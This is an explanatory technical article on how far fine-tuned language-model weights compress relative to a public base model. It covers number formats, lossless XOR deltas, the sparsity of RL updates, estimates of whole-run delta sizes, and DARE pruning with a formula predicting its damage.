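# How far fine-tuned weights compress when the base model is public

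## What a weight delta is and how its size is measured

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input text to predict what comes next. Developers usually set the weights in two stages. Pretraining, by far the more expensive, fits them to a very large body of text and produces a base model. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further for a narrower purpose, such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems, and produces a fine-tune.

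Anyone can download the weights of many base models, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. Suppose a firm fine-tunes one of these on private data and keeps the result confidential. The fine-tuned model may occupy 16 gigabytes, but an outsider who has the base model is missing only the difference between the two. If the firm protects its model by capping how much data can leave its systems, it needs to know how many bytes that difference takes up.

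### Training methods and number formats

Fine-tuning takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies example answers, and each training step shifts the weights slightly to make the model more likely to produce them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

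Either form can adjust every weight in the model. Another option, which takes fewer computing resources, freezes the base weights and trains a small addition to them. The best-known version is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. This trained addition is called a LoRA adapter. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin matrices of rank 16 have about 131,000 in total.

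Most large models store each weight in BF16, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the order of magnitude and seven for the digits, which makes it precise to roughly one part in 256. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) surveyed the language models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, and found that BF16 accounts for most of the bytes. Sixteen bits are two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB. NVIDIA lists 16 GB as the minimum GPU memory for running Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in BF16. The worked example below uses a model of this size.

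### The delta

The weight delta is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, entry by entry:

Δ = W_fine − W_base

If a weight was 0.0312 before fine-tuning and 0.0317 afterwards, its delta is 0.0005. Anyone with the base model and the deltas can add them to recover the fine-tuned model.

A delta has as many entries as the model, so any saving comes from those entries being small and regular. Wang and colleagues report that weights in the models they studied typically have a standard deviation between 0.015 and 0.05. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *D-QRELO* that the average delta entry was below 0.0008 in absolute value in most of the fine-tunes that early compression studies used, but they measured 0.002 to 0.004 in more heavily trained models.

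A delta is small only when the base subtracted is the model that was fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues subtracted Llama 3.1 8B from three of its own fine-tunes and found that the differences clustered tightly around zero. The differences were far larger and much less structured when they subtracted it from three models of the Mistral family, which has almost the same architecture but was pretrained separately.

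### Why engineers began to compress deltas

The original motive for delta compression was to save storage. In 2023, Isik, Kumbong and colleagues presented it in *GPT-Zip* as a way to keep one base and many fine-tunes without storage growing in proportion to their number. A hundred fine-tunes of the example model take 1,600 GB in full, whereas one base and a hundred deltas of 1 GB each take 116 GB.

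Model hubs face this problem on a large scale. In early 2025 Wang and colleagues counted 447,457 fine-tunes on Hugging Face, which made up 99.6% of the language models they identified and 99.2% of the storage. The site has since grown to more than 2 million public models of all kinds, according to Hugging Face (2026), and Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models alone.

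Serving the models to users is the other large cost. Yao, Hu and Klimovic (2023), in *DeltaZip*, cite traffic figures in which the base Llama 3.1 70B handles about a billion tokens (word fragments) a day, two popular fine-tunes about 100 million each, and some others fewer than 10 million. A provider that reserves GPUs for every fine-tune leaves most of them idle, and one that swaps whole models in and out of memory keeps users waiting. DeltaZip holds the base in GPU memory and swaps only compressed deltas. For an input X to a layer of the network,

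(W_base + Δ)X = W_base X + ΔX

so the server can compute the first term in one batch for requests to many different fine-tunes, then add each model's own second term. Yao and colleagues measured 2 to 12 times the throughput of a system that swapped full models. The memory saving is just as plain in tests by Li and colleagues on fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B: eight full models did not fit on an 80 GB GPU, while sixteen fitted in 63 GB once they shared a base and kept deltas at two bits per parameter.

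A newer use of weight deltas is in RL training, where one group of machines updates the weights while another uses them to write answers and needs a fresh copy after each update. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) introduces a system that sends only the changed stored values, which cuts each transfer from 14 GB to 140 MB without loss. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes several similar systems. Successive versions of a model in training differ only slightly, so the hundredfold saving does not carry over to the delta between a base model and a finished fine-tune.

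### Bits per parameter and compression ratio

Two interchangeable numbers express the size of a compressed delta:

bits per parameter = size of the compressed delta in bits ÷ number of weights in the model

compression ratio = size of the 16-bit weights ÷ size of the compressed delta = 16 ÷ bits per parameter

For the model with 8 billion parameters they work out as follows.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the delta | Compression ratio |
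|---|---|---|
| 16 (uncompressed) | 16 GB | 1 |
| 2 | 2 GB | 8 |
| 1 | 1 GB | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 GB | 80 |

A method that keeps only the sign of each entry, such as BitDelta, belongs in the one-bit row. Figures below one bit are averages over all entries, including discarded ones. A method that discards most entries stores no values for them, which lowers the average. Some authors invert the ratio. Li and colleagues, for example, write 1/8 where the table gives 8.

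### What a quoted ratio may leave out

Real files tend to be larger than the sizes in the table. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov, 2025) reports a one-bit delta for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that takes up 2.97 GB. This is about a fifth of the full model's size, while the simple formula predicts a sixteenth.

The gap comes from layers the method does not compress. A language model has an embedding table, which turns each token in its vocabulary into a list of numbers, and an output table, which turns those lists back into tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a list length of 4,096, so each table holds about 524 million weights. At 16 bits per weight, the two tables take 2.1 GB. The remaining 7 billion weights, at one bit each, take just under 0.9 GB, and the total matches the file size.

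This affects larger models less, because the embedding tables make up a smaller share of their weights. In *BitDelta*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) report a ratio of 10.9 for Llama 2 7B and 15.4 for Llama 2 70B. They appear to count deltas in binary gigabytes and base models in decimal ones, which would make the true ratios about 7% lower. Yao and colleagues obtained a ratio of 14 on a 70B Llama model but only 4 on Gemma 2 2B with the same settings, and they also attribute the difference to the embeddings.

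This overhead could be reduced. Liu and colleagues write that they could compress the embedding and output layers further, but left this for later because vocabularies differ between models. Someone with a strong reason to make the file small would probably compress these layers too, so for a question about secrecy the 1 GB figure is a better guide than the 2.97 GB one.

Scale factors, the multipliers that turn a sign into a number of appropriate size, take up very little space. When Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov replaced a single factor per matrix with one per row or column, the file grew from 2,974 to 2,980 MB.

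A method that discards most entries has to store the positions of those it keeps, but some reported ratios leave out this storage. In *DeltaDQ*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024) claim a ratio of 128 for a 7B model by keeping one entry in eight at one bit each. That figure counts only the kept values, although the format they describe also stores row offsets and column indices. GPT-Zip keeps one entry in twenty at two bits each, which would give a ratio of 160 for the values alone, but Isik and colleagues report an overall reduction of at most 52-fold. Positions and uncompressed layers presumably account for much of the difference.

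All of these ratios also exclude the size of the base model, which is needed to use the delta. A provider with a hundred fine-tunes of the same base has to store only one copy of it. If the base is public, anyone who receives the delta can download the base separately.

### Measuring what survives

Lossless compression restores every stored value exactly, so the result needs no testing. Lossy compression restores a model with somewhat different weights that behaves similarly. Hugging Face told Wang and colleagues that lossy compression is not acceptable for the models it stores, because users expect to get back what they uploaded. Someone who wants only a fine-tune's abilities doesn't need an exact copy, but the size of a lossy delta means little without a measurement of how much of those abilities remains.

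The obvious measure, the compressed model's score as a share of the fine-tune's score, misleads, because the base model earns much of that score by itself. The better measure is gain retained, which Li and colleagues call performance retention:

gain retained = (compressed score − base score) ÷ (fine-tuned score − base score)

It equals 0 if the compressed model does no better than the base and 1 if it matches the fine-tune. The two measures can differ widely, as three published results show. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics, MMLU-Pro tests knowledge across many subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending for a short passage.

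| Fine-tune, test and source | Base | Fine-tune | Compressed | Share of score | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5, GSM8K (Liu and colleagues) | 37.76 | 68.84 | 57.70 | 84% | 64% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct, MMLU-Pro (Li and colleagues) | 58.74 | 74.13 | 60.09 | 81% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, HellaSwag (Liu and colleagues) | 78.96 | 78.58 | 78.31 | 99.7% | no meaningful value |

The Qwen3 result comes from a crude method that discards delta entries at random until the file reaches two bits per parameter. The compressed model keeps 81% of the fine-tuned model's score, but the public base alone keeps 79%, so the compressed delta adds almost nothing. On HellaSwag the base scores slightly higher than the fine-tune, so discarding the whole delta would appear to improve the model. Gain retained is not useful there either, because its denominator is negative and close to zero. Both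 measures need tests on which fine-tuning made a clear difference.

Liu and colleagues likewise warn that on tests where the base model already does well, it is hard to tell whether their method or the base deserves the credit. They give most weight to three tests on which base models tend to struggle. But one of these, GSM8K, produced an odd result. Mistral 7B scored 37.76 as a base model and 32.75 after instruction tuning, while an early, uncalibrated version of the one-bit delta scored 38.82. The compressed version probably beat the fine-tune because the rough delta failed to carry over the harm that fine-tuning did to the model's arithmetic, rather than because compression improved the fine-tune.

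Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov report that their compressed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averages 70.23 over five general tests, including HellaSwag, against 69.26 for the uncompressed fine-tune. They give no scores for the base model, so a reader cannot work out how much of the gain from fine-tuning the compressed model kept, and a lead of about one point is weak evidence that the delta survived intact.

Gain retained also depends on the test. In the scores Li and colleagues publish for Qwen3-4B Instruct, their method at two bits per parameter retains 99% of the gain on MMLU-Pro but 73% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, a difference that a single average would hide. Such tests may also miss some of what fine-tuning adds. Liu and colleagues caution that lossy compression could remove part of a model's alignment training, which teaches it to behave as its developers intend, and scores in mathematics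 or programming would show little of that loss.

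## Lossless differences: how many stored values change at all

A lossless delta reproduces the fine-tuned weights exactly, so only its size matters. That size depends on how many stored weights fine-tuning changed and by how much.

### Compressing a fine-tune against its base

*ZipLLM* (Wang, Lan et al., 2026) presents BitX, a lossless compression method for model hubs such as Hugging Face. BitX lines up the weights of the base and the fine-tune in the same order, then applies XOR to each pair, which writes 0 where their bits match and 1 where they differ. It passes the result to zstd, an ordinary file compressor that shrinks long runs of zeros to almost nothing. Because XOR is its own inverse, the receiver can recover the fine-tune by decompressing the file and applying XOR to the result and the base.

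One of their examples shows a single weight in BF16, with the sign, the order of magnitude (the exponent) and the digits set apart:

```
base        1 01111000 1111110   (-0.01550)
fine-tune   1 01111000 1111001   (-0.01520)
XOR         0 00000000 0000111
```

If fine-tuning did not change a weight, XOR gives sixteen zeros. Subtraction would also give zero, but it handles small changes less well. The two numbers above differ by 0.000305, which BF16 writes as 0 01110011 0100000. That string has six ones, while the XOR result has three, and the exponent bits of the differences would vary from weight to weight.

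Within a model family, most of the bits that differ are among the last few bits of each value, and the sign bit almost never changes. Between separately pretrained models, the differences are spread almost evenly across the sixteen bit positions, so there is little pattern for a compressor to exploit.

Wang and colleagues tested the whole ZipLLM system on 3,048 models from Hugging Face, totaling 43.19 TB, and reduced their storage by 54.1%. Part of this saving comes from storing identical matrices only once, which removes 8.3% of the data without using deltas. ZipNN, which compresses each model without reference to a base, saved 33%. If every file were in BF16, ZipLLM's result would correspond to about 7.3 bits per parameter, a compression ratio of 2.2.

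The savings varied widely. For most families, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma, the median saving was roughly 40% to 70%. Qwen models compressed less, partly because uploaders often didn't record which Qwen variant they had started from, so the system grouped models less precisely. Someone who knows the base would avoid that problem. Wang and colleagues left out repositories that hold only LoRA adapters, which are typically about 1% of the size of the base.

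Even so, a compression ratio of about two is low when the base model is available. It suggests that ordinary fine-tuning changes most of the stored values, even if only in their last digits. Some kinds of training leave far more of them unchanged.

### Why a weight can keep its stored value

BF16 can represent only 128 values between one power of two and the next. From 0.0078 to 0.0156, for example, they are 0.000061 apart. If training moves a weight by less than half that gap from its stored value, the result rounds back to the same value. Half a gap is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's own size, so the usual rule of thumb is that updates smaller than about |w|/256 are lost in BF16.

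*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky) shows that RL updates tend to fall below this threshold because of Adam, the optimiser used in most language-model training. For each weight, Adam divides a running average of recent corrections by their typical size. The result is usually close to 1, so one step moves the weight by about the learning rate, however large the raw correction was. The paper proves that a step can't exceed 10 times the learning rate with Adam's default settings, or about 1.4 times with the settings many language-model developers use.

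RL runs commonly use learning rates near 0.000003. Developers cannot raise them much, because rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable in these experiments. Supervised fine-tuning typically tolerates larger rates.

The BF16 value closest to 0.01 is 0.010010, and its neighbours are 0.009949 and 0.010071. If the base model stores a weight as 0.010010, one RL step moves it to 0.010013, which rounds back to 0.010010. The weight must move 0.0000305 to reach the midpoint between two stored values, so the stored value changes only after eleven steps in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky get 13 steps with the rougher threshold of |w|/256. BF16 values are much denser around 0.0001, where a single step carries a weight past about six of them. But such small weights are rare. In five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, 95% to 98% of weights were larger than 0.00077, the size at which a typical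 step just reaches the |w|/256 threshold.

Updates too small to change a BF16 value immediately can still change it later, because the trainer usually keeps a second copy of the weights in FP32, a 32-bit format, where updates add up until they cross a BF16 boundary. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two copies while training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model under five RL set-ups. At each step more than 99% of the FP32 weights changed, but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the BF16 values did.

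They also measured other formats in one of these runs. In FP16, which keeps ten bits for the digits, 2.4% of values changed, and in the much coarser FP8, 0.07% did. The share of values that change therefore depends largely on the number format. A developer who releases or serves a model in eight bits has fewer changed values to send than one who uses sixteen.

The threshold explains the overall share of weights that change, but it predicts poorly which ones will. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) describes an attempt to predict the changed positions from Adam's running averages. The engineers caught only about 30% of the changed positions, and went back to comparing the stored values before and after each step.

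### What changes in a single training step

Most of the recent measurements come from RL systems that send only the changed weight values and their positions to the machines that generate answers.

Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of BF16 values stayed the same from one training step to the next in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The share never fell below 98% in 400 steps. Their system, PULSE, uses this to send lossless patches. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RL over Commodity Networks*, built a similar system called SparrowRL and found that one step changed between 1.12% of values (Qwen3 4B) and 2.56% (Llama 3 8B). On Qwen3 8B, three RL algorithms each changed about 1%. Hu and colleagues tested four model sizes, up to a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, and found that at least about 98% of values stayed the same in each.

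Two companies that run models for other firms report similar results on very large models. Fireworks AI used the technique to support the training of Cursor's Composer 2, a coding model built on an open base. Baseten's *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts* describes updates to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, that use the same combination of XOR and zstd as BitX.

| Source | Model | Values changed per update | Full model | Data sent | Ratio |
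|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky (PULSE) | Qwen2.5 7B | about 1% | 14 GB | 108 MB | 130 |
| Ruan and colleagues (SparrowRL) | Qwen3 8B | about 1% | 16 GB | about 0.2 GB | 79 |
| Hu and colleagues (SparseRL-Sync) | four models, 8B to 671B | up to about 2% | varies | varies | 60 to 101 |
| Hugging Face | Qwen3 0.6B | about 1% | 1.2 GB | 20 to 35 MB | 34 to 60 |
| Fireworks AI | unnamed large model | under 2% | 1,024 GiB | 20.3 GiB | 50 |
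| Baseten | GLM-5.3 | 0.09% | 716.56 GiB | 1.55 GiB | 462 |

The encoding accounts for some of the spread in compression ratios. Hugging Face's format uses four bytes for each position and two for each new value, so when 1% of values change, the difference takes 0.06 bytes per weight instead of two, a ratio of 33. Hu and colleagues obtained ratios of 32 to 54 before they compressed the positions and values, and 60 to 101 afterwards. Baseten's ratio is much higher because very few values changed. The share that changed is close to what Hu and colleagues measured in FP8, so a coarser number format may explain why it is so small.

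Fireworks AI cut its traffic by about 94% over 50 steps. The saving would be 98% based on the average delta size alone, but its system also sends full checkpoints at intervals so that any copy can start afresh.

### From the public base to the finished model

A patch for step 400 works only with the weights from step 399. Someone who has only the public base needs either the whole-run delta, which is the difference between that base and the finished model, or every patch from the run. At 108 MB each, 400 PULSE patches total 43 GB, about three times the size of the 7B model they update.

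The share of values that change over a whole run also can't be inferred from the share that change per step, because the same weights change repeatedly. Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth update, about three quarters of the values that changed in a typical matrix had changed before. If each step instead changed a new random 1% of values, 98% would have changed after 400 steps.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models from before and after full RL runs and counted the weights that differed. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, which they summarise as RL updating 5% to 30% of the parameters. They define RL broadly, including DPO and KTO, which learn from stored judgements about which answers people prefer, as well as GRPO, PPO and PRIME, in which the model writes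 new answers during training.

Nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed entries, except for the small normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The deltas also had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. An outsider therefore could not save space by fetching only certain layers or by rewriting the delta exactly as a product of thin matrices.

These percentages depend on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. BF16 values smaller than about 0.002 lie closer together than that, so a small weight could move to a neighbouring value and still count as unchanged. With the stricter tolerances in their appendix, the percentages are much lower for some models.

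| Model after RL | Method | Unchanged within 0.00001 | Unchanged within 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |

The last column is the relevant one for lossless compression, because the file has to record every changed bit. By that measure, RL changed between about 12% and 50% of the weights in the models the appendix lists, and 25% to 48% in the three models in this table that generated their own answers during training.

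Even long training seems to leave most weights unchanged. In a PRIME run, the share of unchanged weights fell at first and then levelled off at around 80%. About 8% of weights received updates that cancelled out by the end. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL for more than 8,000 steps, over 20 times as many as the PRIME run, and 86% of its weights still matched the base model under the looser tolerance.

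Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) leaves far fewer weights unchanged, only 6% to 15% in the three SFT models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined. They attribute the difference mainly to the training data. When they used supervised fine-tuning to train a Qwen model on its own correct answers, which resemble what it already writes, 91% of weights stayed the same, but DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged.

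This explanation is compatible with the one based on rounding. BF16 determines how far a weight must move before its stored value changes, and updates from familiar data may cancel out more often before the weight moves that far. It is unclear which effect matters more. Mukherjee and colleagues tested gradient clipping, earlier SFT, training length and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but not the learning rate, which Miahi and Belilovsky regard as the main control.

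Most of the RL comparisons start from a model that had already gone through SFT. If a firm applies SFT and then RL to a pretrained public base and keeps both stages private, an outsider has only the public base as a reference, and the delta from it includes the dense SFT changes. The sparse figures apply if the firm starts RL from a public model, either a pretrained base, as when DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained from the DeepSeek-V3 base, or an instruction-tuned model.

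### The size of an exact whole-run delta

A lossless file has to record which weights changed and what their new values are. Suppose a fraction p of the entries changed, scattered without any pattern. Information theory gives the fewest bits per parameter that can mark their positions:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.2, this comes to 0.46 + 0.26 = 0.72 bits per parameter. The example model with 8 billion parameters would need 0.72 GB for the positions alone.

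Writing each new value in full takes 16 bits, which adds 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 bits per parameter. But the receiver knows the old value, and after a gentle RL run the new one is usually close to it. Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005 in their own PRIME experiments. At that rate, a weight near 0.01 could move about 0.0002 in 400 steps, or three BF16 values up or down. Specifying one of those six values takes at most 2.6 bits. Smaller weights can move by more BF16 values and larger ones by fewer, so three bits per changed weight is a reasonable estimate for a run of this kind.

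| Share of weights changed | Positions (bits per parameter) | Total with 3 bits per new value | Total with 16 bits per new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.44 | 1.09 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 1.32 | 3.92 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 1.78 | 5.68 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.50 | 9.00 |

For a model with 8 billion parameters, each total is also the file size in gigabytes. With 20% of weights changed, the exact delta would take about 1.3 GB, a compression ratio of 12. A longer training run or a higher learning rate would move weights further and bring the file size closer to the value in the last column.

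The positions of the changed weights are partly predictable, which could lower the first column a little. Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same model twice with different random seeds. Each run changed about 37% of the weights, and about 60% of those that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 37% expected by chance. An outsider could run similar RL on the public base and use the result to predict the positions. With this much overlap, marking them would take about 0.85 bits per parameter instead of 0.95, which is a small saving for a whole training run.

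Ordinary SFT changes around 90% of weights. Recording which ones changed would take only 0.47 bits per parameter, but almost every weight would also need a new value. ZipLLM's average of roughly 7.3 bits per parameter is therefore a better guide, and it would put the exact delta of the 8-billion-parameter model at about 7 GB.

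## Dropping most of the delta: pruning and rescaling

An exact delta takes about 7 GB after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but a lossy one can be far smaller. Pruning, one lossy method, sets most of the delta's entries to zero and stores only the rest.

### DARE: drop and rescale

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, introduced the best-known pruning method, DARE (drop and rescale). Their aim was to merge several fine-tunes into one model, and they thinned out each delta first so that the deltas would interfere less with one another. DARE needs no data and no further training:

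1. Subtract the base from the fine-tune to get the delta.
2. Set each entry of the delta to zero with probability s (the drop rate), independently of the others.
3. Divide every surviving entry by 1 − s.
4. Add the result to the base.

At a drop rate of 90%, an entry of 0.0005 has a 90% chance of becoming 0 and a 10% chance of becoming 0.005, so its average is still 0.0005. In general, the expected value of an entry Δ after DARE is

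s × 0 + (1 − s) × Δ ÷ (1 − s) = Δ

Each output of a layer is a sum of weights multiplied by inputs, so its expected value doesn't change either. Yu and colleagues offer this as a rough proof that DARE works. But the proof describes the average over many random choices of which entries to drop, and anyone who uses DARE gets only one. It also covers a single layer, while a language model has dozens, with non-linear steps in between.

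How far a single random choice strays from the average depends on the variance. If an entry contributes a = Δx to a layer's output for input x, then after DARE it contributes a ÷ (1 − s) with probability 1 − s, and otherwise nothing. The variance is therefore

a² ÷ (1 − s) − a² = a² × s ÷ (1 − s)

The factor s/(1 − s) is 1 at a drop rate of 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. The standard deviation of the noise in each contribution is the contribution's size times the square root of this factor, so it is three times the contribution at 90% and about ten times at 99%.

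### Results at 90% and 99%

Yu and colleagues tested fine-tunes of Llama, Llama 2 and Code Llama with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including WizardMath, WizardCoder and the instruction-following model WizardLM. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two much smaller language models, on eight language-understanding tasks. Most of their results appear only as graphs, which show little loss at a drop rate of 90%. At 99%, WizardMath 70B still did well on GSM8K, while the 7B and 13B versions failed. WizardLM 70B did worse than this pattern suggests, losing much of its score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, at a drop rate of only 90%.

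*Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives exact scores for DARE at similar drop rates. On GSM8K, WizardMath 7B scored 41.55 with its full delta, 36.62 with 95% of it dropped and 20.39 with 98.75% dropped. The 13B version fell from 47.31 to 46.70 at 97%, then to 21.00 at 99.25%. Llama 2 7B Chat lost more at 95%, falling from 45.17 to 33.54 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

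Rescaling is essential because without step 3, the expected delta shrinks to a tenth of its size at a drop rate of 90%, which leaves a model close to the base. Yu and colleagues compared the numbers that WizardMath 7B computes inside each layer before and after pruning, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity stayed above 0.95 with rescaling, even at a drop rate of 90%, but fell to about 0.85 at 50% and 0.68 at 90% without it. Skipping rescaling usually lowered benchmark scores too, and the loss grew as the drop rate rose.

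Yu and colleagues conclude that DARE works well when the delta entries are small, for example within 0.002, but may fail when they are larger. They tested this on WizardCoder 13B, a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, which Meta had made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of mostly code. WizardCoder's delta entries are usually within 0.0002 relative to Code Llama but often above 0.01 relative to Llama 2. With Llama 2 as the base, dropping 10% of the delta entries cut WizardCoder's score on the programming test HumanEval from 63.41 to zero.

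Pruning the fine-tuned weights is just as destructive. When Yu and colleagues dropped 10% of WizardMath 13B's weights, rather than 10% of its delta, its GSM8K score fell from 64.22 to 0.38. (Wang, Ye and colleagues report 47.31 for the intact model, so scores are comparable only within each paper.) Yu and colleagues take the drop as confirmation that fine-tuning unlocks abilities the base already has, rather than adding new ones. The result is weak evidence for that claim, because the base model probably couldn't tolerate random damage to its full weights either.

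### Why the noise does little harm

Noise three times as large as the signal in every entry need not ruin the model, because each output of a layer adds up thousands of contributions and the noise in them partly cancels.

Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and every delta entry contributes an amount of size a to an output. At a drop rate of 90%, each entry adds noise of about 3a. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of terms, so the total noise is about 3a × √4,096 = 192a. If the delta's own contributions had random signs, they would mostly cancel and add up to about 64a, a third of the noise. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to 4,096a, and the noise would be less than 5% of the total. Real deltas fall between these extremes, but their contributions tend to reinforce one another because training adjusts many weights together to produce the same change in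 the output.

The noise is also small compared with the base model's contribution. Base weights are typically around 0.02 and delta entries in a light fine-tune around 0.0005, so each base weight contributes about 40a. Even if these contributions have random signs, they add up to about 64 × 40a = 2,560a. Noise of 192a is 7.5% of that, which fits the high similarity Yu and colleagues measured inside the model.

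The same arithmetic shows why DARE needs small entries.

| Typical delta entry | Noise at 90% dropped, relative to the base model's output | Noise at 99% dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 7.5% | 25% |
| 0.002 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 450% | 1,490% |

The last row uses the size that Yu and colleagues report for delta entries after continued pretraining. At that size, even a drop rate of 10%, which adds noise only a third as large as each entry, would produce noise half as large as the base model's output.

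### A formula for the damage

The size of the entries is only a rough guide to how much damage DARE will do, because it doesn't reflect how consistently the entries act together. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measures that consistency directly and uses it to predict the damage.

The measure of damage is KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares two models' predictions of the next token, averaged over a sample of web pages, chats, mathematics and code. For a small change d in the weights, the divergence is approximately

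KL ≈ ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ dᵢ dⱼ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly each pair of weights affects the predictions. When d is the delta itself, the terms that pair different weights add a great deal, because training moved those weights together. DARE's errors are independent and average zero, so for them these paired terms cancel on average. What remains is

KL from DARE ≈ ½ × s ÷ (1 − s) × Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ Δᵢ²

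Keeping the size of every delta entry but giving it a random sign produces the same sum, without the factor s/(1 − s). This gives a way to measure consistency. Let ρ be the divergence caused by the real delta divided by the average divergence caused by its sign-scrambled copies. Dividing DARE's damage by the effect of the whole delta then gives

relative damage = s ÷ ((1 − s) × ρ)

A relative damage of 10% means the KL divergence between the pruned model and the fine-tune is a tenth of that between the fine-tune and the base. The formula assumes that predictions are about equally sensitive to weight changes before and after fine-tuning. Shiromani writes p for the fraction of entries kept, 1 − s.

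Shiromani tested the formula on six deltas from models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using two random masks (choices of which entries to keep) for each. Three of the deltas illustrate how well the formula works.

| Fine-tune | ρ | Drop rate | Predicted damage | Measured damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B after RL | 474 | 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| | | 90% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| | | 99% | 21% | 22% |
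| OLMo-2 1B after DPO | 1,012 | 50% | 0.1% | about 0.2% |
| | | 90% | 0.9% | about 1.6% |
| | | 99% | 10% | about 17% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 18.4 | 50% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| | | 90% | 49% | 53% |

For the DPO model, the damage was 1.75 times the prediction at every drop rate. Fine-tuning probably made the model more sensitive to weight changes, since random changes had 1.68 times as much effect on the fine-tuned model as on its starting point. Across all six deltas, the measured damage stayed within a factor of 2.1 of the formula's prediction wherever the predicted damage was below about 50%. The largest of these errors came from R1-Distill, a heavily trained model. Once the predicted damage passes about 100%, both the formula and DARE stop working. For Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct at a drop rate of 99%, the predicted damage is 540%.

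Turned around, the formula gives the highest drop rate that keeps the damage below a chosen level ε:

s = ερ ÷ (1 + ερ)

If 10% damage is tolerated, the implied drop rate is 98% for the OLMo-2 RL model and 65% for Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct. Shiromani also measured ρ for larger models but did not test DARE on them. For the DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B, ρ is 9,844, which implies a drop rate of 99.9%. For the SFT stage of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, ρ is 3.5, which implies a drop rate of 26%.

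That last figure seems to conflict with the finding that SFT models can lose 90% of their delta. The difference is probably due in part to how far training moved the weights. The Olmo 3 SFT stage moved them by 16% of their overall size, and in Shiromani's controlled SFT runs, a given amount of weight change had less effect on the predictions as training went on. The lighter fine-tunes that Yu and colleagues used probably have a higher ρ. The two papers also measure different things. KL divergence counts every shift in the probabilities, including shifts that don't change the answer to a mathematics problem, so the formula is better for comparing deltas than for predicting benchmark scores.

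### Keeping the largest entries instead

Magnitude pruning, an older method, keeps the entries with the largest absolute values and drops the rest. At high drop rates, it usually does worse than dropping entries at random. When Wang, Ye and colleagues dropped 97% of the delta entries in WizardMath 13B, the model scored 46.70 on GSM8K with DARE and 3.11 with magnitude pruning.

The small entries matter because there are many of them. If a delta's entries followed a bell curve, the largest 5% would make up only about 15% of its total absolute size. Magnitude pruning that keeps only these entries would discard the other 85%, along with any consistent effect the small entries have together, while DARE preserves that effect on average.

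Rescaling doesn't fix this. If the entries follow a bell curve, the largest 30% hold about 58% of the total size, so dividing them by 0.3 makes the delta almost twice as large as it should be. When Yu and colleagues tested this on 7B models at a drop rate of 70%, magnitude pruning scored 46.70 on GSM8K without rescaling and 0.37 with it.

Magnitude pruning sometimes outperforms DARE's random dropping. On TruthfulQA, it scored 40.02 against DARE's 33.54 for Llama 2 Chat 7B, and 38.25 against 36.29 for the 13B model. The chat models' deltas may depend more on a few large entries.

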